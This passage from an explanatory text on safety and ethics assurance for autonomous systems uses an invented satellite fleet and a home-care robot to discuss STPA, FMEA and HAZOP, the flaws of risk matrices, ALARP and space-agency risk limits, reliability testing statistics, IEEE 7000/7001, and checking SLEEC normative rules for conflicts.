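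The second row includes an accident in which nothing breaks. Two satellites from different operators are approaching each other. Each satellite's software calculates that climbing is the best way to avoid the other, so both climb and collide at the higher altitude. The tracking data are accurate, the thrusters work, and both programs follow their rules. An analyst who starts by looking for broken parts would find none. In STPA, the control diagram shows the problem as two controllers acting on the same situation with no way to coordinate.

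The analysts then look for causes. A controller acts on an internal picture of the world, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model, and that picture can be wrong. The invented fleet's software might list a satellite as dead although it manoeuvred an hour ago. Or the software might send the right command and a valve might stick, a kind of failure that the analysts can draw from the results of an FMEA. The analysts cannot cross out an entry just because someone on the ground could step in, since STPA assumes the worst case, in which nobody does.

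Leveson and Thomas say their four categories are provably complete. In the workshop presentation *Application of STAMP/STPA to Automatic Control System in Safety Analysis*, Michiura reported a blind spot in them for complicated automatic control systems. Even if the categories are complete, the team still has to think of the circumstances, and using a table doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of one like the university satellite changing its orbit the night before.

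### How many hazards each method finds

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues object that the handbook gives no direct references for this, only a footnote to presentations at Massachusetts Institute of Technology workshops. One published comparison does support the claim. In *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014), Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to Japan's HTV cargo spacecraft. They found every hazardous scenario in an existing fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, as well as further causes. But Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

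Sulaman and colleagues analysed the same car collision-avoidance system with both methods and found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Matching the two lists row by row gives 30 distinct hazards, with 11 found only with STPA, 8 only with FMEA and 11 with both. They report 13 in common, apparently because two of the broader STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. STPA produced more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither method revealed a hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

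FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything. However, the study can't show which method is better, because a different person applied each one. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had five years of research experience. The counts also depend on how finely each person divided the hazards.

The comparison by Heikkilä and colleagues is closer to a satellite fleet because it concerns driverless vehicles that move containers around a port. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP on the same system description, and the two analyses took about the same time. The teams found mostly similar scenarios, many involving commands that came late or in the wrong order, but Heikkilä and colleagues published no counts.

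These results support using two methods, with different people if possible, but give little reason to abandon any one method. For the invented fleet, STPA would suit the decision to manoeuvre, and FMEA would suit the thrusters and sensors.

### Hazards beyond physical harm

British Standard BS 8611:2023 is a guide to the ethical hazards of robots, which include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones (BSI, 2023). The 2016 edition defined ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, according to *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020). It listed 20 hazards under four headings (societal, application, commercial and financial, environmental) and suggested ways to reduce each one and to check that the measure works. Nobody could claim to comply with that edition because the standard offers guidance instead of requirements,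 as the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reports. In an assurance case, an operator would have to show what it did about each hazard.

Winfield and Winkle tried the approach on an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories, recognises its owner and lets parents listen in. Some risks led to modest changes, such as making the bear need sleep so that a child stops playing. They considered the risk of parents relying on the bear as a child minder serious enough to propose removing the function. They also identified hazards that the standard had not listed, including weak security and a lack of data logs for investigating accidents. They warn that the process is subjective and depends on the team's imagination, so the list is only a starting point.

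Guide words can prompt that imagination. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted HAZOP to ethical hazards and tried it on Ari, a humanoid care robot. One of Ari's functions was to offer a video call when it detected that its user might be lonely. They applied the guide word "more" to this function and imagined a user who forgets that the robot is monitoring them, one who stops arranging calls without help, and one who starts to believe the robot's mistaken view that they are lonely. They recorded 21 hazards, although several appear under more than one function. Two of the hazards were missing from BS 8611:2023, namely the user's loss of confidence in their own feelings and changes in what the user associates with socialising.

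The five participants were the paper's authors, and they had time for only two of the robot's three functions. The trial therefore shows that the method can produce ideas, but not that it works better than an ordinary discussion. EHAZOP considers hazards from the user's point of view, which makes sense for a care robot, but the invented operator has to apply the guide words from the point of view of everyone on its list of affected people.

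For the function "photograph the ground", "more" could mean images so frequent that they reveal where a group of refugees has moved. That is intrusive, and it is dangerous if their persecutors buy the images. "Late" could mean a flood map that arrives after the evacuation. The operator's board left the images to a separate review, but the list should still include these hazards so that the review has a starting point.

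Applying the guide word "opposite" to "carry out an avoidance manoeuvre" suggests a move that protects the fleet but endangers someone else. If the satellite's new path takes it close to a spacecraft without thrusters, that spacecraft's owner has a new risk and no way to reduce it. Even if the collision probability stays below the threshold, the owner may have to pay for better tracking or spend staff time checking the fleet's plans.

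The invented operator's list now reads:

| Hazard | Who mainly bears it | Principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A satellite comes too close to another object | Other operators, astronauts, future users of the orbit | Non-maleficence |
| A satellite follows a path that other operators don't know about | Other operators | Non-maleficence, human autonomy |
| The fleet shifts risk or cost to operators that can't manoeuvre | Those operators | Justice |
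| Images expose people who never agreed to it | People on the ground | Non-maleficence |
| Images are missing or late in an emergency | Relief agencies and the people they help | Beneficence |
| Staff can't overrule a satellite in time | Staff, and anyone in the satellite's path | Human autonomy |
| Nobody can reconstruct why a satellite moved | Other operators, investigators | Explicability |

Someone also has to keep this list up to date. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most of the work described so far belongs to "map", which covers the system's context and its effects on individuals, groups and society. The framework's examples of harm also include harm to organisations, the environment and interconnected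 systems, so crowded orbits are within its scope. Under "govern", the invented operator would give each hazard an owner. Under "measure", it might count how often its manoeuvres bring a satellite near a spacecraft that can't move, and under "manage" it would decide how to respond. The framework organises this work but doesn't provide a method for finding hazards, so it can't replace STPA or HAZOP.

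### Ranking the hazards, and why risk matrices mislead

An operator can't deal with every hazard at once, and Heikkilä and colleagues note that neither HAZOP nor STPA gives guidance on which to address first. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one side and severity bands on the other. A hazard's cell in the grid determines its rating.

Suppose the invented operator scores likelihood as 1 for less than a 1% chance in a year, 2 for 1% to 10%, and 3 for anything higher. It scores severity as 1 for losses below $1 million, 2 for $1 million to $100 million, and 3 above that. It then multiplies the two scores. The following hazards and figures are also invented:

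| Hazard | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Matrix score | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A faulty update disables several satellites | 9% | $90 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $8.1 million |
| A leak reveals which images customers ordered | 11% | $2 million | 3 × 2 = 6 | $220,000 |
| A storm damages a ground antenna | 2% | $2 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $40,000 |

The matrix ranks the leak above the faulty update, although the update's expected loss is almost 37 times as large. It also gives the update and the storm the same score, although their expected losses differ by a factor of about 200. Both errors occur because the bands separate 9% from 11% but group $2 million with $90 million. Finer bands would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

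In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Satellite operations often have that pattern, with many small interruptions and very few collisions.

FMEA has a similar weakness. Analysts often multiply ratings for severity, likelihood and detection into a risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 125 on the five-point scales that Sulaman and colleagues used. Their likelihood scale goes from 0.01% to 50%, so the top rating represents a likelihood 5,000 times that of the bottom rating but raises the score only fivefold. Their detection scale also appears to reverse the usual convention. It gives 5 to causes that existing controls will very probably detect, so an easily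 detected fault scores higher than a hidden one.

A matrix is still a reasonable way to record a team's first impressions. Where the operator has estimates of probability and loss, as it does for collisions, it should compare those directly and can check them against a numerical risk target. Other hazards have no natural unit. Winfield and Winkle point out that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as trusting a robot too much, and there are none for exposing a refugee camp either. Giving that hazard a severity of 2 would let the operator rank it beside a damaged antenna, but a reader couldn't tell from the number that it rested on a moral judgement or who would bear the harm. It is better to record in words how bad the harm could be, who would suffer it and whether they could do anything to avoid it.

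## Setting a tolerable risk and the amount of evidence it demands

The hypothetical operator's target is at most 0.001 expected collisions a year from the close approaches that need a manoeuvre. Choosing that figure is partly a moral decision because it sets how much danger other people must tolerate. It also determines how much testing the operator must do, and some targets can be impossible to demonstrate.

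### Three rules for tolerable risk

British law requires whoever creates a risk at work to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the test as weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. A company may stop reducing the risk only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to judge gross disproportion, and ONR has no formula for it. For high risks, ONR starts from a ratio of 10 between sacrifice and risk, a figure taken from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

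Suppose a second tracking service would halve the collision risk of the fleet in the invented example, from 0.001 to 0.0005 a year, and a collision costs everyone affected $200 million in total. The service then prevents an average of $100,000 of damage a year. With a factor of 10, the operator should buy it at any price up to $1 million a year, even though the fleet already meets its target. If the operator counts only the loss of its own $20 million satellite, the maximum price drops to $100,000 a year. ALARP leaves the remaining risk with people whom it would cost too much to protect, and what counts as too much depends on judgements about whose losses to include and how far to favour the people at risk over whoever pays.

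A fixed numerical limit rests instead on the judgement that everyone is entitled to some level of protection, whatever it costs. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, combines the two approaches. HSE treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The requirement to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies mainly between these limits. HSE describes the numbers as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but had no plans to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

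The unit of a fixed limit determines who benefits from it. A limit on individual risk protects the most exposed person, but total deaths can still grow as more people are exposed. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

An operator can also require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railway engineers call this rule GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", and HSE has a similar general aim, that its controls should "improve or at least maintain standards". The rule avoids the need to agree on a number, but it allows today's risk to continue for the people who bear it. Suppose the invented operator's staff used to plan every manoeuvre themselves and missed 1 in 200. Software that also misses 1 in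 200 would satisfy the rule, even though its 0.0015 expected collisions a year exceed the target. If the operator then doubles the fleet because the software can cope, each manoeuvre is as safe as before, but the fleet's neighbours face roughly twice the risk.

For the invented fleet, the best choice is a fixed limit on risk, with ALARP applied below it. A rule based only on cost would give too little protection to the owner of a neighbouring satellite, who gets nothing from the fleet's images and has no say in what the operator spends on safety.

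### Official limits for spacecraft

Space agencies rely mainly on fixed limits. NASA (2026) recommends several in its collision avoidance handbook, which it wrote for its own missions and offers to other operators. The European Space Agency (ESA) makes similar limits compulsory in its *Space debris mitigation requirements* (2023). The U.S. Government's *Orbital Debris Mitigation Standard Practices* (2019) cover a spacecraft's whole time in orbit, and ESA (2024) sets a limit on the danger to people on the ground when a spacecraft re-enters the atmosphere.

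| What the limit covers | Limit | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision probability above which an operator should act | 1 in 10,000 | NASA |
| The same | Below 1 in 10,000 | ESA |
| Collision probability after the manoeuvre | About 3.2 in a million | NASA |
| The same | At least 100 times below the threshold, so under 1 in a million | ESA |
| Chance that a spacecraft hits an object of 10 cm or more during its orbital lifetime | Below 1 in 1,000 | U.S. Government |
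| Casualty risk from one re-entry | 1 in 10,000 | ESA |

If an uncontrolled re-entry would exceed ESA's casualty limit, the operator has to steer the spacecraft down to a chosen area. NASA slides give the same limit for one of the disposal options in the US practices.

For crowded low orbits, ESA also requires the threshold to be low enough to cut a spacecraft's annual collision probability by at least 90% compared with never manoeuvring. ESA chose 90% partly because nobody can reliably track all debris, so satellites can't avoid all of it. Never manoeuvring is an easy baseline to beat, and a 90% cut in the invented fleet's risk from its 1,000 approaches would still leave that risk at 30 times the operator's target.

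The figure 1 in 10,000 recurs with different meanings. For HSE it is one person's chance of being killed in a year. In ESA's re-entry rule it is the chance that falling debris hurts anyone, so if everyone on Earth were equally exposed, each person's risk would be about 1 in 80 trillion. NASA's threshold is the chance of a collision in one encounter, and most such collisions would destroy machines without hurting anyone. An operator that defends its own figure by citing another 1 in 10,000 has to check that both measure the same thing.

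Limits per spacecraft or per event also allow the total risk to grow with the fleet, even when every satellite complies. If each of the 200 hypothetical satellites only just met the US lifetime limit, the expected number of collisions with larger objects before the fleet retired would be 0.2. If each re-entry only just met ESA's limit, there would be about a 1 in 50 chance that one of the 200 hurt somebody.

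Even so, projects struggle to meet these limits. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* reviews how projects deal with the debris rules and lists the casualty limit as still among the most challenging. Among satellite projects in early design, compliance with the requirement to react to collision alerts in time was below 50%.

### From the fleet's target to a limit on missed manoeuvres

If no satellite ever moved, the invented fleet would average 1,000 × 3/10,000 = 0.3 collisions a year, or about one every three years and four months. The target of 0.001 is 300 times lower. If a completed manoeuvre removes the whole risk and a missed one leaves it unchanged, the fleet can miss at most 1 manoeuvre in 300, or a little over three a year.

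Completed manoeuvres still leave some risk, however. With NASA's recommended reduction, each manoeuvre could leave a collision probability of up to 3.2 in a million. Over 1,000 manoeuvres a year, that adds up to 0.0032 expected collisions, about three times the target even if the fleet misses nothing. ESA's stricter reduction could leave up to 0.001, the entire target. Many manoeuvres will leave less than these maximums, but the invented operator can't assume that adopting either standard will keep its total within the target. If each manoeuvre cut the probability to 1 in 10 million, the remaining risk would be 0.0001 expected collisions a year, and the limit on misses would tighten slightly, to 1 in 333. The operator uses 1 in 300 as its working figure, which is exact only if completed manoeuvres leave no risk.

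The calculation also assumes that the software is no more likely to miss a dangerous approach than a mild one. The collision probability of 3 in 10,000 is an average, and the hardest cases may well be the most dangerous. If the missed approaches had a collision probability of 3 in 1,000, ten times the average, the tolerable miss rate would be only 1 in 3,000.

Manoeuvres can also create new dangers, as the hazard analysis showed, and NASA warns that manoeuvring on poor tracking data can make matters worse. NASA's handbook allows new close approaches if none has a collision probability above 1 in 10,000, and ESA applies the same limit for the four days after a manoeuvre. If one in a hundred of the invented fleet's manoeuvres created a new 1-in-10,000 risk, the ten new risks would add 0.001 expected collisions a year. They would use up the whole target even if the fleet missed no dangerous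 approaches and stayed within both agencies' limits.

Approaches below the threshold don't count towards the target. Suppose the invented fleet also had 1,000 approaches a year, each with a collision risk of 5 in 100,000. An operator using NASA's threshold would not act on them, and they would add 0.05 expected collisions a year, 50 times the target for the approaches that do need a manoeuvre. SpaceX, whose threshold is 3 in 10 million, would act on all of them. The operator should publish its threshold alongside its target, because the target doesn't cover the risk from approaches below the threshold.

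### How many trials without a miss

The operator would need about 3,000 years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it was meeting the target. Missed manoeuvres are far more common than collisions, so counting them is more practical.

Suppose the avoidance software misses a fraction p of the manoeuvres it should make, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator wants this chance to be no more than 5% when p is 1 in 300, so that software at the limit would seldom pass by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

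n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/300 the answer is 897.2, so the operator needs 898 trials without a miss. For small p, 3/p is a good approximation, and here it gives 900.

If the software misses once, the operator has to allow for two ways in which bad software could pass, with no misses or with exactly one. The condition becomes:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This raises the number of trials to about 1,420. Allowing two misses raises it to about 1,890.

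The operator has to choose between these plans before it starts. If it could begin with 898 trials and switch to the 1,420-trial plan after one miss, software that misses exactly 1 in 300 would have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it would have two chances to pass.

Software that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, less than a third of the allowed rate, it still has a 59% chance of missing at least once in 898 trials. To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to miss no more than about 1 in 8,500. An operator whose software is only slightly better than the limit should therefore plan for a longer test that allows some misses.

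### What 900 successes can hide

The formula treats each trial as an independent draw from the approaches that the fleet will meet. Suppose the invented operator's engineers produce 900 simulated approaches by making ten small variations on each of 90 recorded ones. If the variations on a recording always succeed or fail together, the engineers have only 90 independent trials, and 90 successes show with 95% confidence only that the software misses fewer than about 1 in 30. In real test sets, such trials are usually partly dependent, and the engineers have to find out how dependent they are.

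A simulator can also omit conditions that occur in orbit. If 2% of the invented fleet's real approaches involved a kind of tracking error that the simulator never produces, and the software missed half of those approaches, it would miss 1 in 100 overall, three times the limit, even if it handled everything else perfectly. Running another million trials in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

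Trials in orbit avoid this difficulty but take time. At 1,000 approaches a year, the fleet needs almost 11 months to reach 898, and its neighbours are exposed to the software's errors in the meantime. A change to the software restarts the count unless the operator can show that the change doesn't affect avoidance. If monthly updates each restarted the count, the fleet would meet only about 83 approaches per version and never reach 898. The surroundings change too, for example when another company launches a large fleet nearby. Topcu and colleagues point out more generally that assurance depends on its context and can't be settled permanently.

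### Very rare failures and earlier evidence

Testing becomes impractical as the tolerable failure rate gets smaller. A common aviation target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need over 340 years, and the software could not change during that time.

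Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about software in 1993, and Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year for life-critical real-time systems. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites Littlewood and Strigini in discussing robots whose failures could be catastrophic, where assessors will see only runs without such a failure. Such a record should raise an assessor's confidence, but the size of the increase depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

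Bayesian inference combines earlier beliefs with test results. It usually needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of belief and uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it.

Suppose an assessor for the invented fleet has confidence θ, before any testing, that the software misses no more than 1 manoeuvre in 10,000. This confidence might come from a mathematical analysis of the code or the record of an earlier version. The least favourable case is that the software misses exactly 1 in 10,000 if the assessor is right, and only just over 1 in 300 if the assessor is wrong, since software barely over the limit is the hardest kind of bad software to expose. After n independent trials without a miss, the assessor's confidence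 that the software meets the limit is at least:

θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(299/300)ⁿ]

The number of trials needed to reach 95% then depends heavily on the starting point:

| Confidence before testing | Trials without a miss |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,588 |
| 50% | 910 |
| 90% | 231 |

The probability that the software meets the limit after 898 trials depends on the probability the assessor assigned beforehand. Under these assumptions, an assessor who started at 50% would end up at about 95%, but one who started at 10% would reach only 67%. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to read the trials alone as making it 95% probable that the software meets the limit. Good earlier evidence can save hundreds of trials, but the saving is only as trustworthy as the 90% figure, because a conservative calculation doesn't correct for an assessor's optimism in choosing it.

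In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended the method to tests that may not be independent, with examples from nuclear power and self-driving cars. They found that unless an assessor has a certain amount of confidence before testing starts, good results eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough. They also found situations in which a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with some, because a long run of successes may mean that the tests resemble one another, while a few failures are a sign that they vary. Assuming independence is sometimes still conservative. Each further failure adds a lot to the testing required.

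The method can also help with updates. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that Littlewood and colleagues have used it for a new system that evidence suggests is better than the one it replaces. The invented operator could therefore carry over some confidence from one version to the next if it had evidence that the new version was better. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad derived worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. A neighbouring operator would probably find such a figure for next year more useful than a limit on p.

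Extremely rare failures are still hard to rule out. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors count earlier evidence, but someone has to produce that evidence, and nearly all the confidence in a failure rate as low as one per billion hours would have to come from it.

### Harms without a common unit

Collisions are easy to count because they are similar enough for a rough total. HSE acknowledges that adding up or comparing more varied harms may require weights that nobody agrees on, such as how to compare the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or how to count irreversible effects on future generations. Harms to privacy and fairness are even harder to add up or compare.

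HSE's experience with domestic gas shows that fairness can matter more than the size of a risk. In the late 1990s, the average person in Great Britain had a 1 in 1.51 million chance each year of being killed by gas, which is below HSE's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk. Gas accidents still caused public concern, particularly where landlords had endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. People objected to who imposed the risk, on whom and why, and lowering the national average would not have addressed that objection.

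The invented fleet's 0.001 expected collisions a year could likewise be spread over dozens of operators, or the same total could fall almost entirely on a few whose satellites can't manoeuvre. The fleet's operator can usefully calculate each group's share, but the shares don't determine what would be fair.

For privacy, even the probability of harm is doubtful. ONR doesn't use its numerical risk framework for security because intelligent adversaries plan, which makes past frequencies a poor guide to the next attempt. Someone who buys satellite images to find a group of refugees can plan in the same way. If the hypothetical operator blurs one camp, the buyer may look for the supply road. The operator would do better to borrow the reasoning behind HSE's upper limits and decide what exposure no group should have to accept, whatever the images would earn. If it instead invented a probability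 and a price for the harm and added them to its collision losses, a profitable enough contract would justify selling the images.

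## Writing requirements that can be checked

An operator that knows its hazards and tolerable risk still has to tell engineers what to build. A requirement is checkable if people who disagree about whether a system is ethical would still agree about whether it met the requirement. It usually has to specify who or what must act, in which circumstances, what they must observably do, and a limit such as a time or a rate. "The fleet shall keep other operators informed" has a subject and a vague action but no circumstances or limit, so the operator and an unhappy neighbour could disagree about whether the fleet met it.

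Requirements can apply to the system's behaviour, to its design, or to the organisation that runs it. One hazard for the invented fleet is that a satellite follows a path other operators don't know about, and the operator could address it in all three ways:

| What the requirement governs | Requirement for the invented fleet | Way of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | When a satellite plans a manoeuvre, the fleet shall send the new path to affected operators within 15 minutes | Run simulated approaches and time the messages |
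| Design | Each satellite shall store the tracking data behind its last 100 manoeuvre decisions | Inspect the software and read the data from a test unit |
| Organisation | Someone with the power to cancel a manoeuvre shall answer the control centre's phone within two minutes, day or night | Make unannounced calls |

A requirement on behaviour addresses the harm most directly and is usually the best choice when someone can observe the behaviour often enough. The stored data are easy to inspect but don't help a neighbour if nobody reads them. The phone matters because a neighbour who receives a worrying message at 3 a.m. needs to talk to a person, which better software can't provide.

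### Two IEEE standards

IEEE 7000-2021 (IEEE, 2021) sets out a process for turning people's values into system requirements. IEEE published it in September 2021, and it became an ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard the following year. It specifies steps for an organisation to follow but doesn't set limits that its product must meet, so conforming to it doesn't guarantee an ethical product.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, explain the steps. (Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.) The organisation first describes the system and where people will use it. It then asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions drawn from moral philosophy:

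- Which human, social or economic values would the system help or harm if many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team's own principles does it affect that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and lists the forms each value takes for this system. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team completes the list using law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. Each form of a value becomes an "ethical value requirement". Engineers identify what could prevent the system from meeting it and write system requirements to counter those threats. A numbered record called the Value Register links every item to the one it came from, so an auditor can trace a software feature back to the value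 it serves.

Spiekermann and Winkler give informed consent as an example of one form of privacy. The resulting requirement is that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople. This is more specific than "respect privacy", but "easy" and "comprehensible" would fail NASA's checklist. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding either such adjectives or testable thresholds, but only the thresholds are suitable for assurance. A team could require that nine out of ten adults without technical training can read the notice and then correctly say who will receive their data. Someone would have to justify that figure, but the tester would not have to choose it.

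Some of these requirements apply only to the organisation. For example, if a shop's app has a button for calling for help, the shop needs enough staff to respond.

The case for asking stakeholders first rests partly on a small student exercise about a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of principles that included privacy named it as the most important ethical issue, while those who had instead visited the shop and talked to customers named helpfulness. The customers' preference doesn't settle the matter, since the later ranking step takes the law into account and can move privacy back up. Students also identified 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits for a telemedicine start-up. These results show that the process produces long lists, but not that it leads to systems that treat people better. The process is also demanding, and the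 chief technology officer of a UNICEF platform estimated that it changes 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again.

IEEE 7001-2021 deals only with transparency, which it grades from level 0 (none) to level 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers and auditors, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels call for documentation and training, while the higher levels call for a system that can explain on request what it has just done or what it would do in a given situation.

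Grading transparency separately for each audience prevents a developer from calling a system transparent because its certifiers understand it, when the people near it cannot tell what it will do next. The invented fleet might need a high level of transparency for accident investigators, who have to reconstruct a collision, and different information for neighbouring operators, who mostly want to know where a satellite is going. A high level does not guarantee that the audience understands the explanation.

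### Capabilities, proxies and exceptions

A SLEEC rule formally expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm as a trigger, a response and exceptions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to derive such rules from principles, using the example of a robot that helps people to dress. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, March 2026) includes this work in a five-stage process: list the system's capabilities, write the rules, check the rules, implement them, and verify that the system obeys them. A project that can't complete a stage goes back to an earlier one or stops.

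The main example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and can call for help after a fall or a fire.

The list of capabilities comes first because a rule can only refer to things the robot can detect or do. Some capabilities create ethical problems, such as a camera, which can affect privacy. Others are needed to meet a norm. For example, a robot with a duty of care needs a way to call someone. In the rule language, names that start with a capital letter are events, such as `HumanOnFloor`. Names that start with a small letter, such as `humanAssents`, are measures, which the robot reads when it needs them.

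The stakeholders then choose a proxy for each principle. For human autonomy, Townsend and colleagues chose the user's assent, which the dressing robot can detect through voice recognition or a touch screen. With a proxy and a capability, the stakeholders can write a rule. ALMI's rule for mealtimes is:

```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
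```

Here `MealTime` is the trigger, `InformUser` is the response, and the second line is the exception clause, which keeps the robot from interrupting a busy user.

Rules often start simple and gain exceptions as people think of new situations. The dressing robot's first rule is to open the curtains whenever the user asks, which respects human autonomy. But the user may be undressed, so an exception clause protects privacy by making the robot refuse and explain why. Refusal may badly upset the user, so a second exception clause makes the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. Each clause settles a conflict between principles in one situation, without ranking human autonomy above privacy in general. The stakeholders decide which principle matters more in each situation, and a different group could decide differently.

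The word "unless" needs care. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It says that she attends if she is not in Rome, but it doesn't say that she stays away if she is, because she might join remotely. An exception clause with no response of its own therefore removes a duty without creating a ban. If the robot must not open the curtains, the rule has to say so. In logic, "A unless B, in which case C" becomes:

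(not B → A) and (B → C)

Troquard and colleagues also noticed that the original curtain rule uses "tell" both for a user giving an order and for a robot giving information. Readers see the difference at once, but an engineer translating the rule into software has to separate the two meanings.

"Highly distressed" is harder to check, because distress comes in degrees. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They apply it even to "dressed". In one example, a user gives tops a score of 0.4, bottoms 0.5 and a dress 1, and counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. Someone in a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and is dressed, but someone in only a shirt is not. A tester can check this rule, and users can set it to match their own standards of modesty. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the robot must either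 open the curtains or leave them closed. For distress, the person concerned may be unable to choose it.

### A fall, a smoke alarm and two repairs

ALMI's other two rules concern emergencies. One covers smoke:

```
R2  when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

The other covers falls and begins with a duty to call:

```
R3  when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
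```

Its exception clause turns that duty into a ban if the user doesn't agree to the call:

```
    unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

R3 protects human autonomy. An adult who has slipped and feels fine can refuse an ambulance. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the robot can end up unable to follow them all. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but R3 forbids one until the fourth. The same conflict occurs with any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall, because the deadline passes before the ban ends.

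Shortening the ban from four minutes to one fixes the problem. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then always has at least a minute in which it may call.

R3 has another fault that doesn't involve smoke. An unconscious person can't assent, so `not humanAssents` is true, and the robot may not call for help during the four minutes when help may matter most. Calinescu and colleagues repair this with a new measure, `userResponsive`, so that the ban applies only to someone who is able to answer and doesn't agree to a call. The robot needs a new capability for this. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to detect a reply. With both repairs, the first line of R3 stays as it is, and the exception clause becomes:

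```
    unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
    then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The repaired rule, which Calinescu and colleagues label R3', covers the unconscious user in its first line, so the robot has to call within four minutes.

### What the checkers detect

Two software tools can look for such faults. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a process algebra, a mathematical language for describing sequences of events, and compares them in pairs. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies given conditions, or proves that none exists. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presented and tested LEGOS-SLEEC.

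Write L(R) for all the histories, meaning timed sequences of events and measures, that obey every rule in a set R. The main faults are then:

| Fault | Meaning | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | The system has broken no rule so far but can no longer avoid breaking one | A history that is lawful so far has no continuation in L(R) |
| Redundancy | The other rules already require everything that rule r requires | L(R without r) is contained in L(R) |
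| Insufficiency | The system can obey every rule and still do something unwanted, c | L(R) and the histories containing c overlap |
| Over-restriction | The system can't do something it is for, p, without breaking a rule | L(R) and the histories containing p don't overlap |

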